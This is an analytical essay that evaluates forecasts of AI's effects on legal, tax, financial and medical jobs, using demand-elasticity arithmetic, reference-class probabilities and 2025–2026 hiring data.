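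In their own table, document review, drafting, due diligence, research, analysis and legal writing made up 51.5 percent of the hours at large firms. If language models saved 40 percent of that time and demand stayed constant, firms would need 21 percent fewer hours. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted almost exactly as many lawyers in 2025 as in 2024, so either firms were saving far less than 40 percent, or clients were buying more work.

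Law firms probably did adopt the technology slowly, and demand for legal work probably grew. Remus and Levy had given three reasons for slow adoption: firms bill by the hour, partners pay for new systems out of their own profits, and many lawyers dislike anything mathematical. They expected this resistance to weaken as clients pressed for lower bills and companies moved work to their own legal departments. Slow adoption was therefore part of their case, but it wasn't why they doubted what the machines could do. Their assumption that demand would stay constant was too cautious. The number of lawyers and the starting salaries at big firms have both risen since, which is hard to explain unless clients wanted more legal work.

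Remus and Levy also argued that AI may not reduce the time lawyers spend on lawsuits. Some legal work, such as incorporating a business or writing a will, ends when the document is correct, so faster software reduces the hours it takes. In a lawsuit, however, how much work one side does depends on how much the other does. If AI saves each side 100 hours of research, both may spend that time looking for arguments the other has not prepared for, and so work as long as before. Better models would not weaken this argument, since they would help both sides.

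There is no good direct evidence yet for the forecast that professional judgement would resist automation. If it is right, lawyers should now be spending fewer hours on each incorporation but about as many as before on each lawsuit of a given size. Invoices from the years since 2023, of the kind Sky Analytics collected, could show whether this is happening.

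## What the forecasts got right and wrong, and why

The table below gives separate verdicts on what machines would be able to do, how widely people would use them and what would happen to jobs. A dash means the forecaster made no claim of that kind. A forecast without a deadline is never counted as a miss, only as a hit if the event has happened or as untestable if it hasn't.

| Forecast | Deadline | Capability | Adoption | Employment |
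|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind (1996, 2013): technology fundamentally changes how people get legal services | 2016, then 2020 | – | Miss | – |
| Susskind (2007): conventional legal advisers become much less prominent | None | – | – | Untestable |
| Markoff's article (2011): software takes over document review and leaves fewer legal jobs | None | Hit | Hit | Untestable |
| Khosla (2012): computers diagnose better than the average doctor | None | Hit | – | – |
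| Susskind (2013): document assembly becomes the lawyer's spreadsheet | 2020 | – | Miss | – |
| Susskind (2013): people describe a legal problem to a computer and it answers | Within new graduates' careers | Hit | – | – |
| Frey and Osborne (2013): computers can do the jobs of 47 percent of US workers | 2023 to 2033 | Too early to say | – | – |
| Thompson (2013): most doctors use a tool like Watson to check for missed alternatives | 2023 | – | Miss | – |
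| Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014): tax software threatens tens of thousands of jobs | None | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 48 percent of Pew's experts (2014): AI and robots displace more jobs than they create | 2025 | – | – | Untestable |
| A.T. Kearney (2015): robo-advisers manage $2.2 trillion | 2020 | – | Miss | – |
| World Economic Forum survey (2015): AI performs 30 percent of corporate audits | 2025 | – | Miss | – |
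| 35 percent of law firm leaders (2015): a legal Watson replaces first-year associates | 2025 | – | – | Miss |
| Richard and Daniel Susskind (2015): too little work remains for most professionals | "Decades" | – | – | Too early to say |
| Remus and Levy (2015): software cannot write legal arguments, and lawyers face no imminent mass displacement | About 2025 | Miss | – | Hit |
| Hinton (2016): deep learning outperforms radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 to 2026 | Hit | – | Miss |

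Five of the six forecasts that machines would become more capable came true, and the sixth has until 2033. The only capability forecast that proved wrong came from the sceptics Remus and Levy, who were right about jobs. But all five adoption forecasts with a deadline were wrong, as were both of the checkable forecasts of job losses by a set date. Counting the forecast of job losses from tax software as correct is generous, because those jobs disappeared for several reasons.

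Only Hinton gave a firm date for a capability that arrived, so the five hits are better evidence of where the technology was heading than of anyone's ability to predict when it would get there. Most of these forecasts were famous, so the counts do not measure how good forecasters are in general.

### Why most of the expected job losses did not happen

Economists often say the predicted job losses didn't happen because machines take over tasks, not whole jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who describe most jobs as bundles of tasks "that must be performed together".

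That fits radiologists and lawyers, but it does not explain why employment grew rather than falling slightly. If demand had stayed constant, even a small saving of lawyers' time would have reduced their number. Employment can also collapse in an occupation that is only partly automated. Handel's article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics shows that the number of telephone operators fell by 90 percent between 1999 and 2018, although the occupation still exists.

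The technology was also weaker than its promoters claimed. Watson struggled with hospital records, and no program could write a competent legal memo until about 2022. These limits are enough to explain why cancer doctors and lawyers kept most of their work until then. But the number of financial advisers rose even though software could already choose a portfolio of index funds in 2010.

Slow adoption explains a good deal of what happened at law firms and auditors. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. Job losses can take just as long. Personal computers spread from the early 1980s, but the United States still had 271,000 typists and word processors in 1999. Four-fifths of those jobs disappeared over the next 19 years. Robot vacuum cleaners went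 on sale in 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers hardly changed between 2008 and 2018.

Yet lawyers did adopt document-review software, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. The number of lawyers has not fallen, nor has the number of radiologists. Past delays in adoption may also be a poor guide to current systems, because generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review.

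The idea that licensing protected jobs fits auditing, where an accountant must sign the audit, and tax preparation, where most American preparers have no credential and the industry lost jobs. It fits paralegals poorly, since they generally need no licence and their number has grown strongly. A licence also protects the partner who signs an audit much better than the junior who checks invoices, because an audit needs only one signature however many people work on it.

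Established firms often absorbed the new technology, as Vanguard and Schwab did with robo-advice. That explains who earned the money but not what happened to jobs, because an established firm can cut staff as readily as a start-up. A profession's survival also depends on more than how well machines do its work. Evans points out that the internet hardly changed what makes a good journalist but destroyed the local monopoly on classified advertising that had paid for American newspapers. The number of American reporters and news analysts fell by 28 percent between 2008 and 2018.

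### What happens to jobs when a service gets cheaper

The other common explanation is that cheaper service raised demand. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal increased the total amount burned. Chang (2026) argues in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* that AI will expand legal work in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from the economist Torsten Slok about law, accounting and consulting. But efficiency does not always increase consumption. As Evans notes, the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand.

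Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the condition. Suppose L people each complete A pieces of work a year, so that together they complete A × L. If competition pushes the price p down to the cost of the labour, then p = w ÷ A, where w is the wage. Customers buy an amount D(p), so the number of people needed is

L = D(p) ÷ A

If the price elasticity e is the same at every price, D(p) is proportional to p^(−e), and therefore to A^e. When productivity rises by a factor A, employment is multiplied by

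A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

| Productivity multiplied by | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −11% | 0% | +12% |
| 2 | −29% | 0% | +41% |
| 5 | −55% | 0% | +124% |

An elasticity above 1 adds jobs and one below 1 removes them, and better technology makes either effect larger. (In the earlier wills example, employment stayed level at an elasticity of 2.5 because that figure compared the start and end of one large price cut. The formula compounds many small price changes, and on that basis the same example has an elasticity of exactly 1.)

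The calculation assumes that wages, population, customers' incomes and the law stay the same, that labour is the only cost, and that people still do part of the work. It also assumes that customers receive the whole saving, which is doubtful. Human financial advisers still charge about 1 percent. *2026 State of the U.S. Legal Market*, a summary of a Thomson Reuters Institute report, describes record law firm profits in 2025 and "aggressive rate growth". Hourly rates can rise while the price of a finished contract falls, but the record profits suggest that firms kept much of any saving.

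If a 25 percent rise in productivity lowers the price by only 11 percent instead of 20, the exponent becomes e ÷ 2 − 1, where e is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 5 percent instead of rising by 12 percent. Employment grows only if the elasticity is above 2.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the slower growth in legal prices after 2008 to the financial crisis, when businesses short of credit bought less outside legal work and relied more on their own lawyers. The slowdown therefore does not prove that software made legal services cheaper.

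### How much more would clients buy?

Bessen estimated that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When cloth was expensive, people had many uses for it that they could not afford. Output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose 100-fold, so employment grew. Once people had enough cloth, they bought little more when its price fell.

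There seem to be no comparable estimates for legal, tax or financial advice, and the indirect evidence for law conflicts. The large unmet need for civil legal help suggests that lower prices would bring in many clients. But Legal Aid Research's *Examining the Real Demand for Legal Services* (2020) summarises work by the legal scholar Herbert Kritzer, who found that whether people hire a lawyer depends more on the type of problem than on their wealth. A Canadian survey from 2006 found no clear relationship between income and hiring a lawyer. If cost were the main obstacle, richer people should hire lawyers noticeably more often. Companies may respond to prices differently.

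Changes in the law are a rival explanation for the demand for lawyers. Reshef and Slattery (2024), in *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, found that legal services grew from 0.53 to 1.15 percent of American private-sector employment between 1970 and 1990. The share was stable for more than a century before that and for 25 years afterwards. They attributed the rise mainly to new legislation and regulation, and did not find technology to be an important cause.

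Their later version, Reshef and Slattery (2026), gives examples. The number of laws that make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer rose from 58 to 184. After Congress strengthened workplace discrimination law in 1991, such cases in federal court roughly doubled within five years.

Rules created work for accountants too. Evans notes that new accounting requirements led to a surge in hiring of certified public accountants. Cheaper service may have raised demand for both professions, but nobody has shown that it caused much of their growth.

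### Why tax preparation shrank while financial advice grew

Good software was available for both tax returns and investment portfolios by the early 2010s. Yet during that decade the tax preparation industry lost jobs, while the number of financial advisers grew.

A household usually needs one federal tax return a year, or two if a couple file separately, and a lower price does not lead it to buy more. Cheaper preparers could attract people who fill in their own forms, but software is cheaper still. Demand for preparers' work therefore probably responds little to price. Paid preparers completed about 9 percent more returns in 2024 than in 2006. If each preparer had also become 25 percent more productive, the industry would have needed 13 percent fewer people.

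Financial advice has no such natural limit, because a client who already has a portfolio may also want help with a pension, an inheritance or a parent's care. Retirement and rising share prices raised demand too, without the fall in the price of advice that the Jevons argument depends on.

Who used the software also mattered. Consumer tax programs let customers finish the whole job themselves, so they competed directly with preparers. Portfolio software left much of an adviser's work undone, and many advisers used it.

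The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the number of tax preparers recovered after 2018 and the number of financial advisers grew more slowly after 2009. Handel writes that only further research could show whether robo-advisers caused a significant part of that slowdown.

### How well people predict AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions made since 1950 of when machines would match human intelligence. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The predictions were often 50 years apart, but more than a third put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they had much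 the same spread of dates as the rest.

The paper also concluded, because of a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently identified experts using a column that instead recorded how each forecaster had reached a prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown.

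| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years (%) | AI more than 75 years away (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54 | 8 |
| Other AI researchers | 27 | 23 |
| Futurists | 47 | 20 |
| Others | 13 | 50 |

The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic group, but the samples are small and the table does not show who was right.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected AI predictions to be poor because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and AI forecasters almost never do. They also argued that people can predict progress fairly well when it needs only steady work, but not when it depends on a new idea. This helps explain why forecasters in 2010 could not say when a program would write a legal memo, since language models depended on methods that nobody had invented. Kearney does not have that excuse, because its forecast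 needed only a reasonable count of the money robo-advisers already managed.

### What forecasters had to gain

Researchers may predict that AI will arrive in about 20 years because that date makes their work look important but is unlikely to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found weak evidence for this explanation and none for the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

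Forecasts can also lean towards early dates even when forecasters are honest. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still describes AI predictions as potentially fairly informative.

Many forecasts about the professions gave shorter deadlines, of five or ten years. Short deadlines may suit a consultancy, because a bank that expects robo-advisers to matter in 25 years has little reason to pay for advice about them now. IBM had Watson to sell, and Khosla invested in technology companies.

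But these interests explain only part of the record. Cerulli also sold research to the investment industry, yet its forecast for robo-advisers was far lower than Kearney's. Frey and Osborne were academics with no product to sell. Sceptics had interests too, because many of those who defended lawyers' judgement were lawyers. A forecaster's commercial interest is a good reason to check the starting figures and definitions, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

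### Were the forecasters merely early?

Defenders of these forecasts say the forecasts were right about the direction and wrong only about the dates. This is largely true of capability, since computers did learn to write legal arguments and diagnose difficult cases. Anyone who ignored that possibility in 2012 because Watson disappointed would have been badly misled.

History also gives some support to the same defence of forecasts about jobs. Somebody who predicted in 1983 that personal computers would eliminate most typing jobs by 1993 would have looked foolish in 1993 but fairly perceptive by 2018. The cotton mills Bessen studied hired more workers for decades while machines improved, and cut jobs only after demand for cloth stopped growing fast enough to offset the labour that machines saved. Employment of lawyers could therefore still fall, even though it has risen since 2008. Bessen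 limited his argument to the 10 or 20 years after 2018, because markets could become saturated and AI could learn to replace whole occupations.

But a later fall may never happen, and until it does, the forecasts of decline can't be called early. Even if it does, they will have been wrong about the timing by many years. A student who avoided law in 2008 because of Susskind's book would have missed at least 17 years of growth in the profession, close to half a working life.

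A forecast can also get the direction right but be too vague to use. Evans gives the example of a 1995 prediction that the internet would destroy the value of physically distributing media. That was right, but it meant very different things for newspapers, record companies and film studios. Similarly, "software will do more legal work" was a sound prediction in 2008, but a law firm could not have used it to decide whether to hire more or fewer graduates.

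The defence would become stronger if fees for standard legal work fell and clients did not buy much more of it. Demand would then look like demand for cotton cloth in the twentieth century, and lawyers would probably lose their jobs as productivity rose further.

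## What the record implies for forecasts made since 2023

Forecasters since 2023 have been able to try programs that write competent legal memos, which those of 2008 to 2015 had to imagine. Some of the new forecasters run companies that build such programs, so they know the technology well but also have a product to sell. They give short deadlines, few of which have passed.

### What the new forecasts say

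The most widely repeated forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The article listed finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. This employment forecast is impossible to refute if "could" is read strictly, but as a prediction of what is likely, it fails if unemployment stays below 10 percent through May 2030.

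Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* how Amodei has changed his emphasis since then. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

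Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a bolder claim with a shorter deadline. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes his February 2026 interview with the Financial Times, in which he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He mentioned lawyers and accountants, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The first statement is a forecast of capability, while the second is also a forecast of adoption, because a task is not automated until people use AI to do it.

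Four months later Suleyman said people had misunderstood him. cxm.world's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* reports that he pointed out, correctly, that he had said "tasks". The Verge's *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* quotes him as saying that sub-tasks such as sending an email would "increasingly" become automated, which "does not necessarily mean that the role goes away at all". This weakened the forecast by dropping the date and replacing "fully" with "increasingly", a much lower standard. The original forecast should therefore still count, and its deadline falls between February and August 2027.

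On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65 percent chance that "AIs that can automate all white-collar work" will arrive before 2028. They defined these as AIs better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This capability forecast states a probability, which most older forecasts did not. If such AI arrives in time, a forecast of 65 percent will have a Brier score of 0.12 and a forecast of 35 percent a score of 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

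Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who expect slower effects, published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on the same day. They called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but wrote that the pace of change in society would be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change". This adoption forecast gives no date or quantity, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

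| Forecast | Kind | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2025): half of entry-level white-collar jobs go and unemployment reaches 10–20 percent | Employment | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Suleyman (2026): AI matches people on most professional tasks | Capability | February to August 2027 |
| Suleyman (2026): AI fully automates most tasks of lawyers and accountants | Adoption | February to August 2027 |
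| AI Futures Project (2026): AI can automate all white-collar work | Capability | End of 2027 |
| Kapoor and colleagues (2026): organisations set the pace of change | Adoption | None |

Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to cause a noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year, according to Lichtenberg. Both forecasts could be right, since McCrory's ends in July 2027 and Amodei's almost three years later. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off".

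### Turning the old record into a probability

The older forecasts can serve as a reference class, a set of similar past cases used to estimate how likely a new forecast is to come true. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a simple estimate. If s out of n past forecasts came true, the chance for the next one is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If six independent forecasts of large job losses all failed, the rule would put a new one's chance of coming true at (0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 1 in 8. The chance is above zero because six failures cannot prove that such forecasts always fail.

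New evidence should then change that figure, and the easiest way to calculate the change is with odds. A chance of 1 in 8 means odds of 1 to 7. If the evidence is three times as likely to appear when the forecast is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 7, or a 30 percent chance. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 7 instead, or a 59 percent chance.

For example, someone might give a steep fall in graduate hiring by 2026 a 60 percent chance if Amodei is right and a 20 percent chance if he is wrong. Such a fall would then be evidence of the first strength. But both percentages are guesses, and another reasonable person could choose 60 and 40.

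The starting chance is just as uncertain. Only two of the older forecasts, law firm leaders' about first-year associates and Hinton's about radiologists, predicted job losses by a date that has passed, and both failed. Adding the undated forecast about tax preparers, which came true on a generous reading, makes one success in three. Another way to estimate the starting chance is to look at how often occupations shrink. About 5 percent of jobs in large American occupations were in ones that shrank by a quarter or more in a decade. The table shows what each starting chance implies.

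| Reference class | Starting chance (%) | With evidence 3 times likelier (%) | With evidence 10 times likelier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six forecasts, none true (the example) | 12.5 | 30 | 59 |
| Two dated forecasts, neither true | 25 | 50 | 77 |
| Three forecasts, one true | 40 | 67 | 87 |
| Large occupations, by share of jobs | 5 | 14 | 34 |

The second row looks more favourable to the new forecasts than the first only because it contains fewer failures. With no past cases, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 50%, which is far too high a starting point for a claim that half of all entry-level office jobs will disappear within five years. The last row draws on hundreds of occupations, but a fall of a quarter in ten years is milder than what Amodei described.

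The older forecasts were not independent either. The World Economic Forum's page on auditing cited Frey and Osborne, who had cited Markoff's article on document review. All the forecasts covered roughly the same decade, in which the American economy recovered from a deep recession and most professions grew. A second financial crisis in 2015 might have made several of them seem to come true at once. Six forecasts that failed for the same reason may provide no more evidence than one or two independent ones.

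The calculation is therefore an illustration, and its 30 percent result is not an estimate of the probability that Amodei is right. It does show how strong the new evidence must be to justify near certainty. Somebody who starts at 1 in 8 must believe that the evidence is more than a hundred times as likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. People can easily reach such a number by mistake if they treat several reports of fast AI progress as independent evidence.

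The AI Futures Project's forecast should be compared with a different group of older forecasts, those about capability. Most of these eventually came true, but only Hinton's had a firm date. They are a good reason to take seriously the idea that AI will one day do all office work, but they give almost no help in deciding whether it will do so before 2028.

More recent forecasts are a better guide to dates, though some have predicted progress that was too fast and others too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own earlier scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, thought she had been too cautious. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year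 the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The best measured figure was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for a model released weeks after her forecast, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### Reasons to expect a break with the past

Cotra was forecasting what METR calls a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

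A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, since 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10. At that rate, if the best model could complete tasks of one working day, the best model a year later could complete tasks of two working weeks. Most of a junior lawyer's assignments are shorter than that. No technology in the older record improved nearly this fast. Document-review software, for example, did the same job in 2020 only somewhat better than in 2012.

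AI may also be speeding up its own development. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive of the group's models. But the evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

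Language models are also far more general than the software of 2011. When a classifier took over document review, a paralegal could spend more time on drafting or on clients' questions. If one model can review documents, draft and answer questions, the paralegal has less work to move to. Bessen's explanation of why automation had spared most occupations relied on machines doing only part of each job.

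Demand would also have to grow faster than it ever did for the older technologies. If lawyers became ten times as productive, as in Amodei's example from May, clients would have to buy ten times as much legal work for all of them to keep their jobs. That might happen over several decades. Lichtenberg points out that such an adjustment takes time, but Amodei expects AI to advance faster than any earlier general-purpose technology.

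The Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that its projections would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than before, and that warning also applies to forecasts made since 2023. In the same release, the Bureau noted that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, but this past pattern cannot establish whether future change will be gradual too.

### Obstacles that have not gone away

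METR's trend comes largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as by running a program's tests. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it for right answers. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. A mistake in a will, for example, may go unnoticed for thirty years, until the family reads it.

Models did worse when METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. But models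 have been changing so quickly that a failure in 2026 is weak evidence about what they will be able to do in 2028.

Software development gives a useful preview, because AI is better at writing code than at most other professional work. Rapid progress in AI does not yet seem to have shrunk the occupation. *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) notes that software developers' share of American employment has been rising and is close to its highest level ever. Programmers write less code themselves, but they now spend time deciding what the AI should build, checking the result and fitting it into products. Smith sees this as an example of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks for people.

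McCrory found no occupation in the government's O*NET database for which Claude handles every task, and found that users who know a subject well get better results and recover more easily from the model's mistakes. But these findings describe how people used AI up to mid-2026, and a more reliable model would need less expert help.

Other obstacles do not disappear when models improve. Some places ban AI legal advice, courts want a lawyer who answers for each filing, and hourly billing gives firms little reason to work faster. These obstacles kept adoption slow in the 2010s. Kapoor and colleagues consider the bans harmful, but they still expect such constraints to limit the pace of change.

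On balance, the old record is a fairly good guide to how fast law firms, clients and regulators will respond to AI over the next two or three years, but a poor guide to what AI will be able to do by 2028. It is also more reassuring for experienced professionals than for beginners. When a court requires a responsible lawyer, one is enough, and she could supervise AI systems instead of four juniors. If the new forecasts are right, the first job losses should therefore appear in the hiring of graduates.

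### Legal hiring in 2025 and 2026

Total legal employment was still rising in mid-2026. Legal services had 1.2235 million jobs in July 2025 and 1.2452 million a year later, a rise of 1.8 percent, according to preliminary official figures in Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*. Some well-known firms, including McDermott Will & Schulte and A&O Shearman, cut staff. But Mehta (2026) reports in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026* that those firms had recently merged or reorganised, which often leads to cuts.

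Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025*, a report by the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), found that American firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 law graduates from that class. This was about 540 (7.5 percent) fewer than the year before, and the first fall since the class of 2014. These firms still hired two-thirds more graduates than in 2014.

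Much of the fall may have nothing to do with AI. The graduating class was 7 percent smaller than the one before, so the share hired by the largest firms barely changed, from 18.3 percent to 18.2 percent. The smaller class makes the fall look less dramatic, though it didn't force the richest employers to hire fewer people, since they have the first pick of graduates. Gray also points to the end of the "talent wars", the fierce competition for beginners that followed the pandemic.

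Timing is another reason for doubt. Large firms usually choose their recruits as summer trainees, about two years before the recruits start work, so they chose most of the class of 2025 in 2023. AI that could draft a competent legal memo had only just appeared, and few partners would have cut recruitment because of it. A shortage of corporate deals that year is a more plausible explanation.

Reclassification after mergers is unlikely to have caused the fall by itself. NALP warned that mergers can change how it classifies firms by size from one year to the next, but a merger makes a firm bigger, so it would normally add graduates to the largest category.

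Jobs for new law graduates fell by 7.7 percent across all employers, partly for political reasons. The federal government froze hiring in January 2025 and hired about 690 new law graduates, down from nearly 1,100, according to LSAC, the council that runs the law school admission test. Public interest organisations hired over 475 fewer graduates. Still, 92.8 percent of the class had jobs by March 2026, the second-highest rate NALP has recorded, and a record 84.6 percent were in jobs where they needed a law licence or were expected to obtain one.

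Gray leaves open whether the drop is a temporary correction or the start of a lasting change partly caused by generative AI. She compares it with falls in 2010, after the financial crisis, and in 2015, when firms were adjusting to new technology and cheaper competitors. Hiring at the largest firms rose for about a decade after the 2015 fall, which is a reason for caution about treating the current drop as lasting. Summer classes have already shrunk again, so NALP expects hiring at these firms to fall further for the class of 2026.

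### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing opportunities for beginners comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared age groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than from lost employment in the exposed ones.

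Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap for young workers widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

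Critics have suggested that higher interest rates caused the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring, or that the fall began too early for AI to be responsible. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that interest rates explain the fall poorly. Their later data strengthen that argument, because the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise three other objections themselves, and these are harder to dismiss. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, so generally weak demand for young graduates could produce much of it. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. They describe their results as early indicators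 and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

The study provides little evidence about lawyers. American lawyers normally spend four years at college and three at law school, so hardly any are younger than 25. The results are more relevant to paralegals and junior accountants, who can start at 22.

McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. This need not contradict the Stanford study, because official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Graduates who have never had a job have no occupation in these statistics, so the measure misses many of the people whom a fall in entry-level hiring would hurt. McCrory also observed that hiring of young people in highly exposed roles had softened.

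### What an exposure category can tell a job seeker

All these comparisons depend on how researchers decide which occupations are exposed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' four exposure categories are less informative than they look.

The categories only rank occupations against each other, and they treat each occupation as a list of independent tasks. Two of the five measures behind them are based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, but none reflects whether one slow task, such as waiting for a client's signature, delays all the others.

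The records of actual use have a different weakness, which is that they match conversations with AI to an occupation's tasks without showing who was asking. A shop owner who asks Copilot to explain a lease could therefore make legal work look more exposed to AI, even if no lawyer used the program. That conversation might have replaced a paid consultation, or the owner might not have hired a lawyer otherwise.

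The categories also do not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them, a distinction that mattered a great deal for young workers' employment in the Stanford study. A student choosing between two occupations rated "very high" would learn more by asking how people in each use AI.

### Telling displacement from a hiring cycle

Firms cut recruitment in every slump, so one or two years of lower hiring cannot show that machines are doing the work. The pattern of the cuts is more informative.

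| What to watch | In a hiring cycle | If AI is displacing beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners and experienced recruits | Both fall, then both recover | Firms keep hiring experienced people but take fewer beginners |
| Hiring when business improves | Recovers within a few years | Stays low although the firm is busy |
| Work completed per employee | Flat or falling | Rises |
| Fields with the largest cuts | Those with the weakest demand | Those where AI does the most work |
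| Young workers' gap when interest rates fall | Narrows | Stays or widens |

The first of these signs is already visible in law. In a survey that Mehta describes, 141 American and Canadian firms hired 3,296 experienced associates from other firms in 2025, compared with 3,039 entry-level recruits. NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026) also reported strong growth in such moves. But a sudden increase in business has the same effect, because an experienced lawyer can start within weeks, while a student recruited today arrives in about two years. The sign would become convincing if the number of beginners were still falling in 2028 after several busy years.

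Law firms' summer classes will give earlier evidence than graduate employment figures. Firms chose the class of 2026 too early for its results to be much evidence about current AI. The summer classes of 2027 and 2028 will be a better test, since partners are choosing them after seeing what much stronger models can do. A fall in class size would be stronger evidence of AI's effect at firms with rising revenue than at firms that have just merged.

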